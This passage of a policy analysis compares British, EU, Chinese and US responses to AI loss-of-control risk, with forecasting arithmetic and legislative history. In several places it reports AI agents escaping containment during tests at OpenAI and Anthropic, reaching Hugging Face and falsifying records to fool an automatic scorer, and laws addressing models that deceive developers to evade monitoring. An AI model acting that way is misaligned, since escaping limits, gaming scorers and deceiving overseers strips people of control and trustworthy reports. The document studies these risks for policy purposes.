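The British record is weakest on legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Burnham's announcement in November contained no such bill. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The disagreement over risks suggests that ministers had not settled on loss of control as a priority.

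The government has instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and tabled an AI amendment to it on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees it as a much bigger change that would give Britain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

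Both could be right, because ministers can take a broad power and use it narrowly. The regulations will show which risk ministers have in mind. It would be strong evidence of concern about losing control of AI if developers had to report near misses, in which an agent exceeded its limits but did no harm. Rules that only made a hospital's IT supplier report attacks within a day would be almost no evidence of that concern. The bill is well advanced. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and Burnham has promised to pass it.

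### Where European law names loss of control

The European Union already has the binding law that Britain lacks. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models. One of its recitals lists unintended problems of control related to a model's alignment with human intent among the risks to consider. Recitals give lawmakers' reasons for a law. They aren't binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

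The Code of Practice of July 2025 is more specific, naming loss of control as one of four risks that developers have to assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

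This makes the phrase "loss of control" less informative in Brussels than in Washington. An EU official who uses it may only be citing the relevant heading in the Code. The best evidence is how the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on these models, uses its powers. Formal decisions rank highest, followed by legally backed requests for information and then official guidelines. Speeches by commissioners are weaker evidence, and resolutions of the European Parliament generally don't bind anyone.

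The recent delay to parts of the AI Act is weak evidence that the EU has become less concerned about losing control of AI, because the delayed rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit. Lawmakers postponed these rules on "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The same amending law gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, and the rules for the most powerful models became enforceable on schedule on 2 August 2026.

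### Who enforces it

Narayan argued in his October speech that early laws to protect child workers in British factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

The AI Office is in a better position than that, but still small. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If the unit divided its staff equally among the Code's four risks, about ten people would work on loss of control. Britain's institute has over a hundred technical experts but relies on companies to cooperate, whereas the AI Office can demand information and access to models.

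The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. They include Marius Hobbhahn, who testified at the Senate's hearing on rogue AI, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. The Commission appointed the panel in June, a month before that breach. From the members' interest in loss of control, we can therefore infer whom the Commission thought worth consulting, but very little about what it concluded from the summer's events.

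The panel's agenda is more informative. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Those subjects suggest that staff were worried about more than hackers.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, sounded calmer that day. She considered the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She had been less definite in April, when she said that the Act covered agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI and that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). Her October remark is weak evidence either way, because she is responsible for the law and would defend it whether or not rogue agents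 frightened her.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took a bolder line in September and called for pacing frontier AI models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Fear of hackers doesn't explain this well, because it would be a reason to improve defences rather than slow progress. But nearly all the companies that would have to slow down are American or Chinese, so a European leader who only wanted time to catch up could have made the same appeal.

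### The first enforcement actions

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them. In August it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This first round was broad, and the copyright demands have nothing to do with loss of control.

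The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic were much narrower. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The office then asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether any of them affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, calls the cases "loss-of-control incidents". American agencies had settled on the milder "control incident" a month earlier.

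*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open a formal investigation in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, which would be the first penalty anywhere for failing to contain an AI system.

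Two rival explanations matter more here than in the United States. A new enforcer wants a first case, and two famous incidents that the companies have already admitted to are a convenient choice. The Commission may also want to show that it can regulate American technology companies. Suppose it had a 65% chance of pursuing these cases this far if its leaders had become more worried about loss of control since July, and a 35% chance if they hadn't. The ratio is 1.9, which raises a 20% estimate to 32%. Opening formal proceedings would raise the estimate further, but the increase should be small because the proceedings have the same origin as the requests.

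The scope of any proceedings would be more informative than their opening. If the Commission concentrates on late notification or weak passwords, it is treating the incidents as ordinary security failures. If it asks whether the developers could have stopped their agents, or orders them to prove that they can next time, concern about control would better explain the proceedings.

### The dispute over research

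It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question when it revealed the inquiry. The Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market, because lawmakers didn't want to burden laboratories with rules meant for products. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission has no case.

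The Commission could argue, among other things, that the exclusion doesn't apply because it doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's systems were real. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

A better argument is that the developers' duties began before the tests. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with its main training run, and the Code calls for companies to assess risks throughout it. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could reply that guidelines and a voluntary code can't extend a law beyond its text.

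The outcome may depend on which model escaped. If it was already on sale, a company would struggle to argue that the test came before the model reached the market. OpenAI's case is harder for the Commission, because an internal prototype that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. But OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. That slightly weakens the argument that the Act didn't apply, although a company might notify the EU just as a precaution.

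This uncertainty makes a formal case stronger evidence of what the Commission believes, because the Commission could lose in court and establish that the Act doesn't reach inside a laboratory, where many loss-of-control incidents are likely to begin. If it only wanted an easy victory, a copyright case might be safer. A proposal to narrow the research exemption would be even better evidence, because a new enforcer can bring its first case without rewriting the law.

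### How to rank Chinese sources

China publishes a great deal about AI, and foreign readers often quote a professor or a draft standard as the government's view. The table ranks the main sources roughly by authority.

| Source | What it can show | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of the Party's Central Committee, and Politburo meetings | Priorities that every ministry has to follow | Brief, general wording |
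| Laws, and plans from the State Council (the cabinet) | Duties and who must carry them out | Drafts can wait for years |
| Ministries and regulators, such as the Cyberspace Administration | What companies will soon have to do | Each promotes its own role |
| Party journals, such as *Qiushi* | Which ideas officials may discuss openly | Authority depends on the author |
| Standards bodies | What broad terms mean in practice | Most standards are voluntary |
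| Scholars and company researchers | Arguments that may later reach leaders | They don't speak for the government |

Party journals are the hardest sources to classify. An article by Xi Jinping in *Qiushi* states the Party's official line and belongs in the top row. One by an academic or a staff writer shows only that the editors found the argument acceptable and perhaps useful. If a phrase from such an article later appears in a Central Committee decision, the leadership has adopted it.

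Chinese policy terms are also hard to translate. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an "AI *anquan*" plan may deal with rogue models, hackers or forbidden political content. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often means that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, not that a model obeys its operators. The test used for American mandates still applies: would the measure be useful if every user were honest and, in this case, loyal to the Party?

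### What the Chinese documents contain

The most authoritative documents give little detail. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi described the risks of AI as unprecedented and asked for early warning and emergency response. The national emergency plan, revised that year, lists AI as a risk alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Officials could use that entry to prepare for runaway agents, but they could also use it for a wave of AI-generated rumours.

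A lower-ranking document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is much more explicit. A national cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 published it in September 2024. Its list of long-term risks included AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and competes with people for control. The revised version of September 2025 added the prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles. The framework isn't binding, and it covers dozens of other risks. But it shows that Chinese officials had a clear idea of loss of control nearly two years before the Hugging Face breach, so it belongs in the baseline.

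Two signals from November 2026 are recent enough to reflect the summer's events. In one, on 3 November, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The agency is powerful, but the promise of legislation is not new, since the State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023. Standards for the "whole life cycle" could cover tests of unreleased models, or only the quality of training data and labels on AI-generated images.

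The *Qiushi* essay of the same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, is far more striking. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan was describing what a Party journal was willing to print, which does not establish that Xi agrees.

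### Domestic control, diplomacy or belief

Even if the Party has not changed its mind, it has at least two reasons to publish such a warning, because fear of AI helps to justify controlling both what people read and what companies build. China's existing rules on generative AI mostly govern content, and they ban output that undermines state power, for example. But the Party could demand more censorship directly. Warning that American-style frontier models may escape would be a roundabout way to get it, and might embarrass the Chinese companies that are building similar models.

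Diplomacy is a better alternative explanation. The essay is about global governance, which China hopes to influence through the United Nations and a new international AI organisation it proposed in 2025. The more dangerous AI appears, the stronger the case for international rules, and for blaming a country that refuses them. China's diplomats have also used this language for years. In their Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, they already insisted that AI must remain under human control.

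The three readings predict different behaviour. Diplomatic messages tend to appear in English and before summits. A government tightening domestic control would write rules about content, licences and user identities. A government that really feared loss of control would burden its own laboratories with requirements, such as testing whether models resist shutdown, even if that let American companies get further ahead. It would also send officials instructions in Chinese that foreigners weren't meant to notice.

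Suppose that, if the leadership hasn't updated, diplomacy has a 50% chance of being the main motive behind what *Qiushi* publishes on AI risk, domestic control 30% and the editors' own interest in the subject 20%. The chance of an essay this alarming within a year might be 12%, 3% and 10% respectively. The weighted average is:

(0.50 × 0.12) + (0.30 × 0.03) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.089, or about 9%

If the leadership had become more worried, the chance of the essay appearing might be 25%. The ratio of this to the chance if the leadership had not become more worried is 2.8, enough to raise a 20% estimate of increased worry to 41%. The result depends mostly on the figure for diplomacy. Someone who thinks diplomacy had a 30% chance of producing the essay would get a ratio of only 1.4.

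Secrecy also makes silence hard to interpret. If a Chinese company's agent escaped a test, the company might tell only its regulator, which could order changes without making them public. The lack of a Chinese disclosure like OpenAI's is therefore little evidence that such incidents don't happen or that officials don't care about them. Procurement notices, job advertisements and new standards are harder to hide, because companies and applicants need to read them.

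### The three systems compared

Each government should next produce new evidence on the dates below. China's parliament usually opens its annual session on 5 March, and its work report and legislative plans will show whether the planning agency's promise has turned into a bill.

| | Strongest signal so far | Weakest point | Next dated event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The prime minister publicly adopts his technical institute's warning about control | No law obliges developers to contain their models | 9 December 2026: National Cyber Action Plan. The institute's proposals for international standards are due before the G20 meets in Miami |
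| European Union | Legally backed demands for details of every containment breach at OpenAI and Anthropic | The Act may not cover tests on unreleased models | December 2026 or January 2027: reported decision on formal proceedings |
| China | *Qiushi* warns that models show signs of escaping human constraints | Outsiders can't tell whether the leadership shares that view | March 2027: annual session of the National People's Congress |

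## How concern becomes binding rules, and how long it takes

Congress has passed no law like the European Union's AI Act. An American official who becomes worried about losing control of AI has to find someone with the power to impose binding rules on developers, and then overcome opposition from everyone who can block those rules.

### Six routes to a binding rule

The times in the table are rough, and start when somebody has a serious proposal.

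| Route | Who can block it | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone statute | Committee chairs, leaders of either chamber, 41 senators, the president | One to several two-year Congresses | Take It Down Act, 2025 |
| Provision in the annual defence or spending bill | Senior members of the committees that write the bill, party leaders, the president | Up to a year | National AI Initiative Act, in the defence act for 2021 |
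| Executive order under existing powers | The president, judges, the next president | Weeks to months | Biden's AI order, 2023 |
| Agency enforcement | The agency's leaders, judges | One to several years | FTC order against Rite Aid, 2023 |
| State law | State legislators, the governor, judges, Congress | Months | California's SB 53, 2025 |
| Court ruling | Judges, or the parties if they settle | Years | Suit against Character.AI, 2024 |

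The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. New Jersey Globe credits Francesca Mani, a teenager who campaigned for it after a deepfake scandal at her school. Senators introduced the first version in June 2024, and Trump signed the law 11 months later. A bill on containing AI agents would face much more opposition because it would impose costs on some of the richest companies in the country. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, still had to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

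Sponsors of smaller proposals like to attach them to the defence act because Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, and the proposals then don't need a separate vote. But congressional leaders can remove these additions. In 2025 supporters of a federal block on state AI laws tried to put it in the summer budget bill and then in the defence act, and it was dropped both times after members of both parties objected.

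A president can act faster, but only with powers Congress has already granted. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report safety tests of their most powerful models, including tests for self-replication. This binding federal duty had some bearing on loss of control, but it lasted less than 15 months because Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

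Enforcement and lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a settlement can change how one company behaves without creating a rule for the others. In December 2023, the FTC barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for five years over conduct that had ended in 2020. In October 2024, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. A judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product.

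### How often bills become law

Nay's *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (2017) counted nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (3.6%) became law. The rate has since fallen to less than 2%, with Congress enacting 274 of more than 15,000 bills in 2023 and 2024.

Getting through committee greatly improves a bill's odds of becoming law. GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation, found that about 15% of bills introduced in 2013 and 2014 got past committee, and that about 21% of those became law. Jay Obernolte's bill on CAISI has got past committee, but a starting estimate of 21% would now be much too high because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill expires. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills the same week, but the bills have to start again in committee.

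These percentages leave out bills that become law inside other bills. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, who call these bills hitchhikers, found in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. Tracking bills only by number therefore misses more than half of the Senate bills that become law. Searching the final defence and spending acts for distinctive phrases from the original bill, such as "loss-of-control scenario", works better.

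The averages also mix very different bills. Bills to rename post offices pass easily and raise the passage rate, while senators often introduce bills they know will fail, which lowers it. A bill that requires powerful companies to do something new probably has a below-average chance of passing outside a crisis, but its chance may be much higher than average during one.

### Why rules arrive in bursts

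The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed hundreds of people in and around the federal government and tried to explain why some ideas suddenly become possible. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three mostly independent streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists develop, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a crisis or an election gives advocates a chance to join all three. It usually closes soon, because attention moves on or the people in office change.

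Kingdon's theory predicts that when a proposal succeeds, specialists will have written most of it before the window opens. A window in 2023 and 2024 closed before any proposal was ready. Chuck Schumer's group of senators spent a year reviewing AI (Jalonick, 2024), then published recommendations for committees to turn into bills. In November, after Republicans won the Senate, Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) cited experts who thought that only portions of the plan might survive and that the resulting bills would favour industry.

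This time, several draft texts already exist. If Kingdon is right, the first federal law on advanced AI will closely resemble one of them and contain few duties designed in response to the Hugging Face breach. A detailed new containment rule that appears in no earlier bill would be evidence against his theory.

Baumgartner and Jones, cited earlier on bursts of congressional attention, call their theory punctuated equilibrium. They argue that a small group of officials and companies often controls a policy and keeps it stable by promoting a favourable image of it. Critics who lose in one place try another, such as a court, a state legislature or a rival committee. When one of these takes up the issue, others tend to follow, and policy can change far more than recent trends suggest.

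Nuclear power was one of the theory's main examples. In the 1950s one congressional committee and one agency both oversaw and promoted it. In the late 1960s and 1970s opponents won hearings in other committees, and the original arrangement collapsed. The theory is a reason to watch which institutions claim jurisdiction over AI, and not to assume that a law will be about as likely next year as it is this year.

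Neither theory predicts when a burst will come, and Kingdon's has the further weakness that a window is easier to identify after a policy has passed. Still, together with the percentages, the theories are a reason to keep two estimates, one for a quiet year and one for a year with both a major incident and a new majority.

### How long earlier alarms took

The time from a warning to a binding rule depends on which warning you count from. In these cases, it is measured from a documented warning inside the US government to the point when a rule binds people outside the government.

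| Danger | Official alarm | Binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | April 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 15 months |
| Ozone loss from aerosol sprays | June 1975 | Federal ban on most uses, March 1978 | 33 months |
| Ozone loss worldwide | June 1975 | Montreal Protocol, in force January 1989 | 13½ years |
| Pandemic infection at work | November 2005 | Emergency standard for health care, June 2021 | 15½ years |

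Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned President Truman in April 1945 that atomic weapons might one day put civilisation at risk. Fifteen months later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the government ownership of nuclear material and imposed severe penalties for revealing secrets. The law was largely about keeping the bomb from rivals, partly because the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early in 1946 had helped the supporters of secrecy. The wider danger took much longer to address. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970.

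The ozone case is more encouraging. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In June 1975 a federal task force called this a legitimate cause for concern. Oregon banned sprays containing the gases that year, and federal regulators banned most of them in 1978, using laws on toxic substances and on food, drugs and cosmetics. The federal ban came seven years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The international agreement came after that discovery, and after DuPont, the largest producer of the gases, decided to support limits.

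Pandemic preparedness shows how concern can fade before it produces a binding rule. The White House published a national influenza strategy in November 2005, and the swine flu pandemic followed in 2009. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which can fine employers, began work on a general rule to protect health workers from airborne and other infections. It asked for public comments in 2010, finished consulting small businesses around the start of 2015, and shelved the project in 2017. The rule still didn't exist when COVID-19 arrived. The agency issued an emergency standard in June 2021 and withdrew most of it six months later.

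Four delays between concern and binding rules, drawn from three subjects, are too few to establish a base rate, and famous cases are unlikely to be typical. They do suggest that rules come sooner when the government already controls the technology, as it did with atomic technology, or when companies have a substitute, as aerosol makers did. They also suggest that rules take longer when they would cost many employers money to prevent something that seems to have gone away, as the infection rule would have for many thousands of them. AI resembles the ozone case in that a rule could target a handful of companies, but those companies have no substitute product to sell.

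By October 2023, a federal order had named AI evading human control as a danger. If that was the first official warning, federal policymakers have since gone more than three years without a lasting rule on containing AI models, while California adopted one in less than two.

### What three states already require

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one that followed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, he then convened a group of experts who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the legislature based the next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* dates SB 53's introduction to 7 January 2025 and its enactment to 29 September.

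The legislature's findings in SB 53 list loss of control, along with hacking and biological attacks, as a possible result of "malicious uses and malfunctions" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The law defines a loss of control that causes death or injury as a "critical safety incident". The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

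The largest developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The plan has to cover models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around human oversight. These developers also have to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

A law that names loss of control may still set its reporting threshold too high to cover the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident so far. Nobody died or was injured, so the breach fails the first test. The agents did work on falsifying records, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

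| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Loss of control | Named | Almost certainly, since it shares California's template | Named, in the same words |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
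| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Notable addition | Reports on internal use | Registration of large developers | Yearly independent audits |

BillTrack50 gives the Californian penalty. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates, deadline and fine for New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois fines, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template.

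The Illinois audits are the biggest addition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, would have an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company examine its unredacted records every year from 2028. But the auditor would check whether the company follows a plan that the company itself writes.

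Illinois also shows how fast a state can act. A senator filed an amendment with the AI text on 19 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), and the bill had cleared both chambers by 29 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Having two earlier laws to copy must have helped.

That was five days before the agents reached Hugging Face, so all three state laws predate the breach and can't be evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The states also acted without waiting for the federal government to be convinced. Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for use "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A large developer is unlikely to write one safety plan for California and another for everyone else, so three states may set the practical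 standard for the country while most federal officials still think mainly about hackers.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws (pre-emption). The Trump administration has tried to achieve some of the same effect without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law.

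The threat alone can have an effect, even if EPIC is right about the law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based on notices. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

Congress is arguing over the wording of a federal AI bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed seven weeks of consultation and is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Companies would report incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to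 Capitol Releases.

Those are the main subjects of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. If the bill set a ceiling, Congress's first law on advanced AI could leave developers with weaker duties than they have now. In November Trahan called for a floor, under which stricter state laws would survive. Someone would then have to decide whether a 15-day reporting deadline with one definition of an incident is stricter than a 72-hour deadline with another.

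Supporters of a single federal standard reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and that federal agencies have classified information that states cannot see. But a strong federal standard could reduce duplication without cancelling state laws. California can already let a developer meet its reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and the Illinois text has a similar provision. A federal ceiling on state rules would most benefit those who want a weaker federal standard.

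A vote for pre-emption is hard to interpret as evidence of a member's beliefs. The member may support the FRONTIER Act because it regulates developers or because it stops states from regulating them more strictly.

### A new Congress and a possible new committee

*Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor. Mike Johnson, who gave one narrow AI bill floor time in September, will lose that power, and Josh Hawley will no longer chair his subcommittee.

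Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote on 19 November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and 11 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator votes. A bill that Trump dislikes will probably have to be part of a larger bill he wants to sign.

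In a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader, Senator Hickenlooper asked the next leader to consider banning AI that improves itself, to stop systems from advancing "beyond our ability to control them" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). That phrase describes loss of control rather than misuse. But he also called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election, and gave jobs, energy bills and water as other reasons for concern.

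He also suggested a select committee on AI, as several others had done. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted one with subpoena power and with members and leaders from both parties (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Solender reports that Ted Lieu privately pitched the idea to Democratic leaders in the House, though some members objected that it would take work from existing committees.

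The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (2026) proposes a committee of both chambers, citing the danger of AI systems that do AI research. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird prefers a commission that includes outsiders, and cites the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. That commission led to a major intelligence law two years after Congress set it up.

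Whether a new committee could send bills to the floor matters most. Many select committees can only investigate and recommend, so they would add hearings without removing an obstacle. The atomic energy committee could write bills, which made it unusually powerful. It was also central to Baumgartner and Jones's account of nuclear power, and for much of its existence it promoted the industry it oversaw. A single expert committee on AI could act faster than the "scattered" committees described in the eNCA article, but it would also give companies a single place to lobby.

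Creating the committee would be weak evidence that Congress is worried about losing control of AI, since the subjects Gallego listed for it range from elections to energy. It would be better evidence of how soon Congress will act on AI. Either chamber can set up its own select committee without the president, so if neither has done so by the summer of 2027, AI is probably a lower priority than Democrats said it was.

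### Whether a rule needs believers

Much of Congress could vote to bind AI developers without thinking that loss of control is likely. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, describes two possible coalitions. One would join progressives with populist Republicans who worry about jobs, children and the power of large companies. The other would join moderates of both parties who want American AI to succeed with some safeguards. The first might pause AI development and the second might fund safety research, and neither would have to agree on whether a model could escape its developers.

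Gallego similarly wrote in his letter that Congress needn't settle every expert disagreement about "timelines or probabilities" before acting. The history supports him. Many who voted for the Atomic Energy Act cared most about secrecy, and DuPont had commercial reasons to accept limits on its gases. Hawley's case for liability rests on treating AI agents as products, so it would apply equally to ordinary products such as lawnmowers.

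The objection is that motives affect what a rule covers. A coalition worried about jobs might tax data centres, and one worried about children might require age checks. Either could pass a strict law that doesn't address whether a company can shut down its own agents. Beliefs also matter after a law passes, because officials decide which violations to pursue and what guidance to write. An indifferent attorney general could leave SB 53's provisions on deceptive models unenforced for years.

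Both arguments seem right, but about different people. Somebody who believes in the danger usually has to write the clause and keep it in the bill, while the majority only has to find the clause acceptable. SB 53 passed one committee by 13 votes to 0, and it is unlikely that all 13 members had a considered view of models deceiving their developers.

This makes the passage of an AI law weaker evidence than it seems that a government has changed its mind. Suppose Congress had a 30% chance of passing some law on advanced AI in 2027 if its leaders had become more worried about loss of control, and a 20% chance if they hadn't. If we had thought there was a 20% chance that they had become more worried, the law's passage would raise our estimate only to 27%, because the law was just 1.5 times as likely if they had. For a law that made developers prove they could stop their own agents, the chances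 might be 12% and 3%. Its passage would be four times as likely if leaders had become more worried, so it would raise our estimate from 20% to 50%.

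## Making a forecast and keeping it up to date

A useful forecast answers a question that a stranger could settle by reading published documents. The forecast that a federal rule on loss of control is "likely before long" can't be proved wrong, because it doesn't define what counts as a rule or set a deadline. A better question is whether, by 31 December 2027, a US federal law or rule in force will require frontier developers (the few companies that train the most capable AI models) to test for, report or prevent loss of control, with a penalty for not complying.

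### Writing a question that can be settled

Even that version leaves room for argument, so the forecaster has to make some rulings before estimating anything:

- A "law or rule" is a federal statute, regulation or order that applies to frontier developers in general. A settlement with one company doesn't count, and neither does a condition in a government contract.
- It is "in force" if a company that ignored it on 31 December 2027 would already be breaking it.
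- It covers "loss of control" if the duty applies to a model that escapes or evades its operators when no user told it to.
- A "penalty" is a fine, a ban or a criminal charge. Displeasing the White House isn't one.
- Someone other than the forecaster reads the text and decides.

Events in 2026 came close to several of these lines, which shows why they matter. In May and June, researchers asked a panel of experts when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

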